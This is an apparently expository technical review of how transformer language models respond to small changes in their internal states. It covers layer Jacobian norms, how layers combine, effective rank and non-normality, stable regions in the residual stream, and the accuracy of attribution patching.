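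The remaining candidate is Garcia's algorithm, which would estimate the spectral radius rather than the spectral norm if it has no transpose step. The difference between the two depends on the matrix. For a large matrix with independent random entries, the spectral norm is about twice the spectral radius. For a matrix with one dominant direction, J = σuvᵀ, the only nonzero eigenvalue is σ times the dot product of u and v. If u and v are unrelated directions in 1,024 dimensions, their dot product is typically about 1/32, so a spectral norm of 32 would come with a spectral radius of about 1, a difference similar in size to the gap between the two GPT-2 studies.

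The calculation shows only that a missing transpose could explain the whole difference. For that, the update Jacobians would have to be strongly non-normal, and Fernando and Guitchounts found that training makes the early and middle layers of OLMo 3 7B more non-normal. But Garcia's description may omit a step that the program performs. The code is public, so this should be easy to check.

Vo and Tong's numbers could also be too high. They write that their approach relies on "numerical differentiation". They may mean automatic differentiation, but if they used finite differences with a very small step, rounding errors would add noise to every entry of the Jacobian. Independent errors with a standard deviation of σ in a 768 × 768 matrix produce a largest singular value of about 2σ√768, or 55σ. An error of 0.5 per entry would thus give a norm of about 28 even if the true Jacobian were zero.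 Errors that large would mean the computation had seriously failed, and nothing in the paper indicates that it did.

The published results don't show which set of norms is more accurate. One could settle most of the question on a single prompt in GPT-2 small by computing the exact update Jacobians of each sublayer and of the whole layer at the last token, taking their singular values, and running Garcia's iteration on the same matrices. This needs at most a few thousand backward passes per layer. Until someone does this, the size of a typical spectral norm in GPT-2 is uncertain by a factor of ten, and only the high value in the first layer and the rise in the last appear in both studies.

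### Growth of the residual stream

A layer's Jacobian norm could depend on its depth simply because the residual stream grows from layer to layer. Layer normalisation divides by the stream's scale s, so the update Jacobian shrinks as 1/s if all else is equal. In GPT-2 XL, the length of a token's vector grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer on average, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers. Garcia's norms for GPT-2 medium fall from 1.82 at layer 1 to 0.75 at layer 20, or about 4.6 per cent per layer.

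The two rates match closely, but this may be a coincidence, since they come from different models and the weights also change with depth. Conjecture found that in GPT-2 small and medium, the attention and MLP output matrices, which write to the residual stream, grow with depth. The matrices that read from the stream stay roughly constant after the first few layers. Larger output matrices raise the Jacobian norm, and a larger residual stream norm lowers it. If both grew at the same rate, the effects would cancel and the Jacobian norms would stay flat. A decline like Garcia's would mean that the stream norm grows faster than the output matrices, provided that the gates and the learned gains do not change much.

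The first layer fits this account better. The stream there holds only the embeddings, so s is presumably small. Conjecture also found that some reading matrices start out very large and then quickly shrink. Both would make the first layer's Jacobian large without a special phase of feature extraction.

In Pythia-410M, growth of the residual stream cannot be the main influence on Garcia's norms, which rise nearly twelvefold from layer 12 to layer 23. The factor 1/s could produce this rise only if the stream shrank to about a twelfth of its length.

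Farid measured a quantity that allows for some of this growth. The relative exponent of a layer is

log σ₁ − log(‖x_out‖/‖x_in‖)

where σ₁ is the spectral norm of the layer's full Jacobian over the whole prompt, and x_in and x_out are the residual stream before and after the layer. If a layer merely doubled every vector, σ₁ and the growth ratio would both be 2 and the exponent would be 0. A positive exponent means that the most amplified change grows faster than the stream itself. This is a sensible correction, because the next layer normalises its input and therefore responds to the size of a change relative to the stream.

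Farid computed the exponents on eight 16-token prompts for public checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and Pythia-160M, which has 12. Before training, the exponents fall with depth, from 1.20 in the first layer to 0.53 in the last for the smaller model and from 1.19 to 0.39 for the larger one. This means the most amplified change grows 3.3 times as fast as the stream in the first layer and about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast in the last.

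This decline is probably the clearest evidence for the growth explanation. The weights of an untrained network come from the same random distribution in every layer, so a trend with depth must come from the inputs. Each layer adds an update of similar size to a residual stream vector that grows longer with depth, which brings the layer's Jacobian closer to the identity. The vectors of different tokens may also become more alike with depth, which would weaken the response of the attention weights. Farid's data are not enough to separate the two effects.

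In Pythia-70M, the mean exponent over the layers was 0.75 before training and 2.32 after it. Pythia-160M started lower, at 0.59, and reached 2.17. Neither model had levelled off by the final checkpoint. After training, the most amplified change in a typical layer grows about nine to ten times as fast as the stream, compared with about twice as fast before. The exponent already subtracts the stream's growth, so that growth cannot explain the increase. In Pythia-70M, the last layer's exponent had fallen from 0.53 to 0.22 at step 128, and all the layers became more expansive only later. The response of the network as a whole increased much less than that of the individual layers.

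The relative exponent removes only the growth within one layer. The update Jacobian still depends on the stream's norm, which has built up over all earlier layers. A fuller test would multiply the norm of each update Jacobian by s at the same token. If the products were constant across depth, the profile would be due to the scale of the stream alone. Neither Garcia nor Vo and Tong report s.

Farid's values also suggest that Garcia's are low. Farid used power iteration to estimate the largest singular value, and the average exponents imply typical spectral norms of at least nine or ten if the residual stream vector is longer at the end of the network than at the start. The geometric mean of Garcia's 24 norms for Pythia-410M is about 3. This comparison is only suggestive, because Pythia-410M is larger than Farid's model and the prompts were different. Farid includes the skip connection, but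 that can account for a difference of at most 1 in any layer.

### Attention, MLP and normalisation measured separately

Jaca and colleagues analyzed the components of a layer separately to find out which expand small changes and which shrink them. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They repeated the analysis on Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and report qualitatively identical results.

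Both the MLP and the attention component had a spectral norm above 1 in every layer. The MLP's stretching increased towards the final layers, as did the size of the activations that control its gates. These values do not include the derivative of the normalisation, so one cannot convert them into norms of update Jacobians or compare them with either GPT-2 study without the value of s at each layer.

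Jaca and colleagues divide attention's response to a small change into a mixing part, in which the attention weights stay fixed, and a routing part, in which they change. They argue that the mixing part can amplify a change by at most the norm of the value and output matrices, because each token's attention weights sum to 1, so any further amplification must come from routing. To check that routing is active, they measured how evenly the heads spread their attention. The entropy of the weights was between 40 and 80 per cent of its maximum, so the heads were far from attending to single tokens.

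The argument about mixing holds for one output token at a time, but Jaca and colleagues measured the norm for all N tokens together. They found that it grows approximately as √N and attribute this to the nonlinear interaction between tokens. Mixing alone gives the same growth when all the tokens attend to the first one, so the scaling does not show that routing is responsible. Castin and colleagues found that the growth rate in BERT and GPT-2 depends on the model and the text, so √N is not a general rule.

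Jaca and colleagues regard normalisation as the counterweight to this expansion, although dividing by s shrinks changes only where s is greater than 1. They also describe the direction that normalisation cancels as the most expansive one, but their component norms do not show which directions the MLP and attention amplify most. The skip connection then carries the cancelled part forward. For a small change δ in the stream, the squared length after a sublayer is

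‖δ‖² + ‖Jδ‖² + 2δᵀJδ

and the last term can be negative, so a sublayer with a large norm can still shorten some changes.

They also shifted one token's starting vector by small random amounts and measured the size of the effect after each layer. The effect grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, it was almost exactly proportional to the size of the initial shift, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007.

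This profile looks quite different from the component norms. The MLP stretches its input most near the output, where the perturbation shrinks. The perturbation would grow throughout if each layer multiplied it by a norm above 1. Jaca and colleagues state that the overall amplification is consistent in magnitude with the component norms, which is hard to reconcile with a long plateau. The mismatch probably arises because a spectral norm measures amplification along one component's most amplified direction, whereas a random shift is spread over many directions and also passes through normalisation and the skip connection. Jaca and colleagues interpret the late contraction as the model committing to a next token, but they did not test this.

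## How the Jacobians of successive layers combine

A small change in the residual stream passes through every remaining layer before it reaches the prediction. The spectral norms of those layers' Jacobians limit how much the change can grow, but the actual growth can be smaller because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer amplified.

Suppose two layers both have the Jacobian diag(3, 0.1). Their product is diag(9, 0.01), so a change along the first axis becomes nine times as long. If the second layer's Jacobian is diag(0.1, 3) instead, the product is diag(0.3, 0.3), and every change shrinks to 30 per cent of its length. Each layer has a spectral norm of 3 in both cases. The singular values of the combined Jacobian also multiply to 0.09 in both cases, because the alignment of the layers' axes affects only how unevenly the combined Jacobian stretches different directions.

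Between these extremes, if the first layer's output turns by an angle θ before the second layer acts, the largest gain is about 9 cos θ, which is 6.4 at 45° and 1.6 at 80°. In 768 dimensions, the angle between two unrelated directions is typically about 88°, so two unrelated layers rarely amplify the same direction.

The skip connection reduces the effect of misalignment between layers. Suppose each layer triples one direction and leaves the other unchanged, which gives a full Jacobian of diag(3, 1). Two aligned layers then have a largest gain of 9, and two layers with swapped axes have a gain of 3 in both directions. The second layer no longer cancels the first layer's gain, but the combined gain is still only a third of the upper bound given by the product of the layers' norms.

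### Cumulative Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents

By the chain rule, the response of the last layer's output to a small change in the first layer's input is the product of the full Jacobians,

P = (I + J_L) ⋯ (I + J₂)(I + J₁)

with each factor taken at the stream that the prompt produces on entering that layer. This is the cumulative Jacobian. For a whole prompt, each factor is an nd × nd matrix, and the response of token i to token j sums over every route between them. A change at token j can move to a later token in one layer and from there to token i in another.

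The causal mask lets a token affect later tokens but not earlier ones, so a change to one token's state can't come back to it through other tokens. The Jacobian of a token's state with respect to its own state at an earlier layer is therefore exactly the product of the same-token Jacobians of the layers in between. This product doesn't include the token's effect on later tokens or the effect of earlier tokens on it.

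Gains over different numbers of layers are easier to compare as rates. If σᵢ is a singular value of the product of T layers, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

χᵢ = log(σᵢ)/T

using the natural logarithm. In the example with two layers, the largest exponent is log(9)/2, or 1.10, when the layers are aligned, and log(0.3)/2, or −0.60, when they are not. It can never exceed the average of the logarithms of the layers' spectral norms, which is 1.10 in both cases.

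One usually computes the exponents by starting with a few perpendicular vectors and multiplying them by one layer's Jacobian at a time. After each layer, one makes the vectors perpendicular again, adds the logarithm of each vector's length to a running total for that vector, and rescales the vector to length 1. Multiplying all the Jacobians together first is riskier because the singular values of the product can differ by more than the roughly seven digits of precision in a 32-bit number, and rounding then destroys the small ones.

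The exponents depend on the input. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and Bec, 2023) shows that the largest exponent of a trained classifier forms ridges in input space. These ridges separate regions that the network assigns to different classes, so small changes to the input grow most near the boundaries between classes.

Farid found that training made every layer of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M far more expansive, but the exponent of the whole stack rose much less, from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger one. Farid measured this difference with coherence, the logarithm of the stack's largest singular value divided by the sum of the logarithms of the layers' largest singular values. Coherence equals 1 if each layer's most amplified change lies in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. In Pythia-70M, coherence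 was 0.67 before training and 0.36 after it. In Pythia-160M, it dropped by more than half, from 0.52 to 0.22.

An exponent of 1.1 over six layers means that the most amplified change grows about 700-fold. With perfect alignment, the same layers would amplify it tens of millions of times. Part of the 700-fold gain comes from the growth of the stream itself. Farid's averages imply that, relative to the stream, the most amplified change grows roughly tenfold or less in both models, before and after training.

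### Coupling in ResNets and language models

*Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) measured alignment in ResNets, which are image classifiers with skip connections, before anyone had measured it in language models. Li and Papyan compared the top singular vectors of the update Jacobians. In trained networks, these vectors matched across depth, and the left vectors also matched the right ones, so successive layers read from and wrote to the same few directions. In fully connected networks, there were at most as many of these directions as classes. Alignment was absent before training and in networks without skip connections.

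Once alignment began, the largest singular value of the i-th layer was about 1/i. The gain along the shared direction is then 1 + 1/i, which gives 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, and the product after n layers is n + 1. The representation grows by the same amount at every layer, consistent with Li and Papyan's observation that the successive states of an image are equally spaced along a line. Strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reinforced the alignment. In a simplified model that penalises the Jacobians directly, one optimal solution has perfectly aligned layers. Gains along a shared direction multiply, so each layer needs only a small one.

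Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, looked for something similar in more than 30 language models, including all four sizes of GPT-2. They took the update Jacobians of two layers, J_l = U_l S_l V_lᵀ and J_m = U_m S_m V_mᵀ, and used the top K singular vectors of layer m to form

A = U_mᵀ J_l V_m.

If the layers share their top K singular vectors, A equals S_l, the diagonal matrix of the top K singular values of J_l. The coupling score is 1 − ‖A − S_l‖ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K), where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The score compares the layers' left singular vectors with each other, and likewise their right singular vectors. For K = 1 it is u_mᵀ J_l v_m / σ₁, which reduces to (u_m · u_l)(v_m · v_l) if J_l has rank one.

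In trained models, A had a clear diagonal for many pairs of layers, while untrained models showed no such pattern. Most comparisons used same-token Jacobians on real prompts. Coupling also appeared between different tokens, though less consistently when the Jacobians described the effect of one token on another. In Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, coupling grew throughout training, most strongly between neighbouring layers.

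Aubry and colleagues then averaged the coupling over all pairs of layers and plotted it against each model's mean score on six public benchmarks. Coupling accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in scores (R² = 0.8). Parameter count, depth and vector size predicted the scores less well.

This does not show that coupling improves a model. More training data, for example, could raise both coupling and benchmark scores. Several of the models are also related, such as Llama 2 and the Code Llama models that Meta trained from it, so the plot has fewer independent cases than points. The Pythia result has a similar weakness, since almost anything that rises during training will correlate with accuracy. The same problem affects an experiment with three small vision transformers, which found an R² of 0.93 between coupling and accuracy but pooled checkpoints from successive stages of training.

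The score is also hard to compare between models because it is usually nonzero even when two Jacobians share no directions and A is zero. With K equal singular values, this baseline is 1 − 1/√K, which is 0.68 for K = 10 and 0.95 for K = 400. A model with a flatter spectrum can therefore score higher without being more coupled. In the benchmark comparison, K was a tenth of the vector size, or about 77 in GPT-2 small and 819 in the largest Llama 2 model. Unless the plotted scores correct for the baseline, part of the correlation could come from the models' width and spectrum. The diagonal patterns in A do not depend on the baseline, so they remain good evidence of coupling.

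### Depth regimes in three larger models

Fernando and Guitchounts studied full Jacobians, including the skip connection, in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. The first two have 32 layers and d = 4,096, and Gemma has 42 layers and d = 2,560. For each layer, they used the final token of each of 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

They distinguish three regimes in Llama. Layers 0 to 4 are strongly non-normal, with condition numbers around a million. In layers 5 to 19, the condition number falls to between 100 and 1,000, and only 17 to 30 per cent of the eigenvalues have an absolute value above 1. In layers 20 to 31, the condition number rises again to between 100,000 and a million, and the Jacobians become closer to symmetric.

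They measured this last change by self-alignment, the overlap between a matrix's top 64 input directions and its top 64 output directions. A symmetric matrix has a self-alignment of 1, and unrelated directions give about 0.016 for d = 4,096. The table gives averages over the early, middle and late layers.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
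| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

The late layers are closest to symmetric in every row, including the untrained one. Training lowered self-alignment throughout OLMo, most of all in the middle layers.

The update Jacobians do not follow this trend. In Llama, their self-alignment stays below about 0.20 at every depth, but they shrink relative to the skip connection. The ratio of the update's Frobenius norm to the full Jacobian's falls from 0.963 to 0.518. If the update's trace is small, the typical stretch by the update falls from about 3.6 to about 0.6. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the layers move from rotation towards symmetry with depth, but the learned part of each layer remains non-normal. The full Jacobians look more symmetric in late layers mainly because the identity matrix makes up more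 of them.

Their evidence for rotation is also weaker than it seems. About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues are complex, which means that the layer rotates the corresponding directions as well as stretching them. But almost any large matrix without special structure should have a high share of complex eigenvalues. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers, for example, has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99 per cent of its eigenvalues are complex.

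### The effective rank of the whole stack

Differences in how much the layers stretch different directions compound with depth. If every layer stretches one direction 10 per cent less than another, the first has been stretched 29 times less after 32 layers. The cumulative Jacobian can therefore have a much lower effective rank than the Jacobian of any single layer.

Fernando and Guitchounts measured effective rank with the entropy formula. In Llama, it is about 436 for the last layer's Jacobian alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers' Jacobians, out of 4,096 directions. In Gemma, the product over all 42 layers has an effective rank of 5.9.

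To find out how much of this collapse comes from training, they compared trained and untrained OLMo. In the untrained model, the effective rank is about 4,006 for the last layer alone and 326 for the full product. In the trained model it is about 42, which they describe as two orders of magnitude below initialisation. The 42 almost certainly refers to the full product, because a later table gives 55.5 for the same stack computed slightly differently. On that reading, the effective rank of the full product falls about eightfold, from 326 to 42. The fall is two orders of magnitude only when 42 is compared with 4,006, the value for a single untrained layer.

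The true difference may be larger. For the two models with d = 4,096, Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the top 512 singular values when multiplying Jacobians, which caps the effective rank at 512. The untrained product has a nearly flat spectrum, so 326 is probably a considerable underestimate of its effective rank. The same cap seems to apply to the 436 for Llama's last layer. The cap has little effect on effective ranks such as 6.7, because a few singular values carry nearly all the weight.

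### Removing the non-normality

Fernando and Guitchounts next tested whether the non-normality of the layers causes the collapse. Any square matrix F has a Schur decomposition,

F = Q(Λ + N)Q*

where Q is a unitary matrix (the complex counterpart of an orthogonal one), Q* is its inverse, Λ is diagonal and contains the eigenvalues, and N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. N is zero exactly when F is normal. They multiplied N by a factor in every layer, left Q and Λ as they were, and recomputed the effective rank of the full product.

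| Model | N removed | N unchanged | N doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

In untrained OLMo, the effective rank hardly changed. In the trained models, removing N raised it about sixfold. Replacing N with random numbers of the same total size raised it further, to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so the collapse depends on the learned structure of N. Replacing Q with a random unitary matrix in each layer raised the effective rank to only 16.5 in Llama but 305 in OLMo. The common basis that Q provides therefore matters much more in OLMo.

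Non-normality clearly contributes to the collapse but does not explain all of it. With N removed, the effective rank in Llama is still only 45 out of 4,096, so Fernando and Guitchounts's claim that the bottleneck "largely dissolves" is too strong.

The test also changes the singular values of each individual layer. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5) has singular values of about 4.06 and 0.06. Removing its N leaves diag(0.5, 0.5), which stretches all directions equally. Part of the increase in effective rank may therefore come from flatter spectra in the individual layers, and not from a change in how they combine. The test also doesn't show whether the model needs its non-normality to predict text, because it changes only the product of Jacobians and nobody ran a model with the modified layers.

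### Two limits of these measurements

The first limit is that Fernando and Guitchounts computed each Jacobian on a one-token prompt, where every head copies the token with a weight of 1. In a real prompt, a head may give the token's own vector a weight of 0.05, which makes the copying term 20 times smaller. The single-token Jacobians may therefore greatly overstate what attention copies from a token to itself. They also leave out the key and query terms and everything that attention reads from other tokens.

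The product of these matrices is also not the derivative of any single run of the model. Each Jacobian is taken at the layer input recorded while the model processed the whole text, but the layer is then run on that vector alone. Its output generally differs from the next layer's recorded input, where the next Jacobian is taken.

The second limit is that the eigenvalues come from Jacobians averaged over the 1,000 samples. If one sample's Jacobian rotates a plane by 60° and another's rotates it by −60°, their mean is half the identity, which halves vectors in the plane without rotating them. The Schur test also used the averaged Jacobians. The cumulative products probably did too, since the unmodified stack in the test has an effective rank of 7.1, close to the 6.7 reported earlier.

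Ostrow and colleagues' theory of the Jacobian lens describes what such an average keeps. The lens averages the cumulative Jacobians from a token's state at one layer to the final states of later tokens. The gain of the average along a direction v is the product of three factors:

- the average gain along v in the individual Jacobians
- lag coherence, the extent to which the responses at different later tokens point the same way
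- context coherence, the extent to which the responses agree across prompts

Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. If the Jacobian at each prompt amplifies v strongly but maps it to a different direction, the average Jacobian may barely respond to v. In a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial task, changing each of the three factors changed the order of the lens's main directions as predicted, with a few exceptions.

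Averaging can also hide a steep spectrum. Ostrow and colleagues construct matrices with the same rapidly falling singular values, assigned in random order to a shared set of directions. The average of many such matrices has a flat spectrum, so its effective rank is much higher than that of any one of them.

### Coupling without forward alignment

Fernando and Guitchounts also measured forward alignment, the overlap between the top 64 output directions of one layer and the top 64 input directions of the next. In Llama it averages 0.016, the same as for unrelated directions. This does not necessarily contradict the coupling that Aubry and colleagues found. Coupling compares the output directions of two layers with each other and their input directions with each other, whereas forward alignment compares one layer's output directions with the next layer's input directions.

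The difference is easiest to see with two layers whose update Jacobians each have rank one and a singular value of 1, written J = uvᵀ. Such a layer takes the component of the change along v and adds that amount along u. In the table, different letters stand for perpendicular directions.

| First update | Second update | Coupling | Forward alignment | Largest gain of both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
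| aaᵀ | aaᵀ | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| baᵀ | baᵀ | 1 | 0 | 2.41 |
| baᵀ | cbᵀ | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| baᵀ | dcᵀ | 0 | 0 | 1.62 |

In the second row, the layers are identical and therefore perfectly coupled. Both read a and write b, so neither responds to the other's update, and the updates add. After 32 such layers, the gain along a is about 32. In the first row, each layer reads the direction it writes, so the gains multiply, reaching 2³², or about 4 billion, after 32 layers.

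Trained language models may be closer to the second row. If neighbouring layers had identical singular vectors, their forward alignment would equal each layer's self-alignment. Llama's update Jacobians have low self-alignment, and their forward alignment is also low, averaging 0.019. OLMo's forward alignment is higher, averaging 0.060 overall and between 0.09 and 0.15 in layers 6 to 14, so training produced some coordination between neighbouring layers there.

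Aubry and colleagues found that the residual stream's length grows roughly exponentially with depth in most trained models. They derive such growth from a simplified model in which all layers share the same singular vectors and the left vectors equal the right ones (the first row of the table). Li and Papyan did find left and right vectors aligned in ResNets, but the low self-alignment in Llama suggests that the two sets differ there, which casts doubt on this explanation. The stream can also grow exponentially for other reasons, such as weights that increase with depth.

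Part of the difference between the two studies' results may arise because Aubry and colleagues used real prompts and various values of K, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts used single tokens and the top 64 directions. Farid's results are still consistent with the distinction. Coherence fell during training in the small Pythia models, while coupling rose in the large ones. Coherence, like forward alignment, depends on whether a layer amplifies what the previous layer has just written, so it can fall even as the layers share more of their singular vectors.

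## How far the linear approximation can be trusted

Any prediction from a layer's singular values relies on the approximation f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ. If f is twice differentiable, the error is at most ½L‖δ‖², where L bounds how fast the Jacobian changes along the step. Halving a small step cuts the error to about a quarter, and the error relative to the predicted change to about half. The approximation is accurate for small enough steps, but L varies between layers, prompts and directions, so one has to measure the usable step size in each case.

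A single GELU neuron at z = 0, where the output is 0 and the slope is 0.5, follows this pattern at first:

| Step in z | True change | Linear prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 0.116 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.50 | 0.341 |
| 3 | 2.996 | 1.50 | 1.496 |

Doubling the step from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the error. Tripling it from 1 to 3 raises the error only about fourfold, because the neuron is almost linear again, with a slope that has settled near 1 and differs from the slope at the operating point.

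### Sources of curvature

An MLP's curvature comes from its activation function. The second derivative of GELU is φ(z)(2 − z²), which peaks at about 0.80 at z = 0 and is negligible beyond |z| = 4. Neurons that are firmly on or off respond almost linearly, so most of the curvature comes from neurons near their threshold.

In attention, the curvature comes mainly from the softmax. Suppose a head gives a token a weight of 0.01, and the token's score then rises by 4.6. The derivative of the weight with respect to the score is 0.01 × 0.99, so the linear approximation predicts a new weight of about 0.056, but the true weight is 0.5. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small weight α becomes large only once the score has changed by about log(1/α). When a token attends to itself, the score is curved as well, because the same vector supplies both the query and the key.

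Layer normalisation adds curvature because its divisor s depends on the input. The approximation error depends on the length of the step relative to the centred input c. For a step perpendicular to c and a tenth as long, the derivative's prediction of the change is off by about 5 per cent. If the perpendicular step is as long as c, the normalised vector turns by 45°, and the predicted change is 31 per cent longer than the actual change.

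The linear approximation is least accurate along c itself, where the derivative is zero because lengthening or shortening c changes only s. For example, x = (3, −1, −1, −1) is already centred. Subtracting half of x, or even 99 per cent of it, leaves the normalised vector unchanged, as the derivative predicts. Subtracting twice x gives (−3, 1, 1, 1), which reverses the normalised vector. The predicted change is still zero, but the true change has length 2√d, or about 55 in GPT-2 small before the gain, and no step can produce a larger one. A second-order correction would not help, because all the higher derivatives along this line are also zero, apart from the tiny effect of ε.

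The linear approximation's error can be small for moderate steps through one layer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the predicted and true changes in a layer's output for 46 randomly chosen Jacobians, with steps from −0.5 to 0.5 times a given vector. The error was consistently around 5 per cent for steps smaller than a tenth of that vector. If curvature were the only source of error, the relative error would shrink with the step. So if it stays level down to the smallest steps, part of it must come from something else, such as rounding.

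### Stable regions

Much larger steps, passed through many layers, give a different result. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the last token's vector after the first layer for two prompts. They then ran the first prompt with its vector, A, replaced by A + α(B − A), where B is the vector from the second prompt, for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For each α they measured how far the final state had moved, as a share of the distance at α = 1. If the rest of the network were linear, this share would equal α.

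For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very", the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed at first as the activation moved from the first prompt's value (A) to the second's (B), then jumped, and then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. A Jacobian taken at A describes only the first flat part. If the slope there were a tenth of the average slope from A to B, the Jacobian would predict a tenth of the change that a full step to B produces.

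Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token prompts from English books, with OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion. Randomly initialised models gave nearly straight lines. The jumps became sharper with training and with model size, so over steps this long, the linear approximation is worst in large, trained models, which are the ones people most want to understand. They also saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

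A single path usually crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of MLP gates in the last layer changed sign along the way. The output can therefore stay almost constant while the gates change, so counting gate sign changes is a poor way to find where the linear approximation fails.

The post *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* traces the effect in GPT-2 Large. The jump gradually sharpened as more layers separated the altered vector from the point of measurement. Fixing the MLP outputs at their average along the path removed the flat parts completely, but fixing the attention outputs in the same way had little effect. Baroni and colleagues' version of the model without layer normalisation gave almost identical curves. The Frobenius norm of the MLP Jacobians spiked at the boundary in every layer. A Jacobian norm measured on real prompts therefore describes the flat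 parts and misses the most sensitive points, which lie between prompts.

Flatness is also specific to real activations. In *Interim research report*, Stefan Heimersheim rotated the vector entering the second layer of GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping its length. The predicted probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, a step of 0.68 times the vector's length. Vectors drawn from a normal distribution did not behave this way. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) likewise finds plateaus around real activations but not around random points from the same distribution. A Jacobian computed at an artificial input, including an average of real activations, may therefore overstate how sensitive the model is on real text.

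Later work on larger models found more structure. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, passed circles of activations through several layers of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters. The output changed fastest near the middle of the path between two natural activations, so the layers pull the two apart and create a barrier between them. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance usually shared one flat region. The height of the barrier distinguished natural from artificial pairs with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Natural activations also sit in a region where the layers lengthen vectors modestly, and the layers lengthen vectors more on either side of it. In OLMo and some layers of Qwen, the reversed activation −x sits in a smaller region of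 the same kind. The researchers used circles because steps along a straight line eventually make the vector so long that normalisation hides everything but its direction. In some experiments they removed all the context except the first token, which limits what attention can contribute.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether a single matrix could describe the response to large steps. If a matrix J maps a step δ to the response, the response has squared length δᵀJᵀJδ, and the steps in any plane that produce a response of a given length form an ellipse. They rotated an early activation towards mixtures of two directions and recorded the angle at which the late-layer response crossed a threshold. They then fitted these angles with a curve that has an adjustable exponent p, where p = 2 gives an ellipse.

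For random directions and principal components, p was close to 2. For directions that separate two concepts, such as masculine and feminine text, it was about 2.3. This result held in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a step about 5 per cent longer than an ellipse would imply. The departure from a single matrix is therefore consistent but small, and a test with random directions alone would miss it because it appears only along directions that carry meaning.

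### Attribution patching

Interpretability researchers routinely use the linear approximation in a method called attribution patching. To test whether a component matters, the exact method, activation patching, replaces its activation a with the value a′ it takes in another prompt, runs the rest of the model and measures the change in a score M, such as the log-probability of the right answer. This needs one run per component. A prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, so patching each one would take 2.7 billion runs. Attribution patching estimates the change as ∇M(a) · (a′ − a) for every component, using two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

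Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two kinds of important components that this estimate misses. The first involves saturated attention. If a head gives one of two tokens a weight of 0.99, small changes in the score barely change the weight. A replacement that lowers the score by 9.2 reduces the weight to 0.01, but the linear estimate is about 0.90, so the head seems hardly to react. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly for each replaced query or key and using the gradient only for the steps after it. This fix produced most of the improvement on Pythia-12B.

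The linear estimate can also miss a component's effect because of cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the linear estimate overstates the second effect by 5 per cent, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one later layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

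Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of attribution patching into a quadratic term, ½δᵀHδ, and a remainder that grows with the cube of the step. H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. Computing the quadratic term requires only one more backward pass, because the software can compute Hδ without building H. Their five-step version divides the replacement into five steps and corrects each one. The table gives the mean error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence, and in the fact task it must recall a fact.

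| Model and task | Attribution patching | With quadratic term | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

In Pythia-410M, the quadratic term doubled the error because the step was too large for a second-order approximation. The errors on the fact task are harder to explain. They stayed above 40 per cent, although adding up the gradient along the path from a to a′ gives the exact change if the steps are fine enough. A jump between the sampled points could cause this, but integrated gradients, which samples ten points, gave an error of 40.6 per cent on Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as the five corrected steps. Since the two methods agree with each other but not with the measured effect,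 they may well be estimating something slightly different from it.

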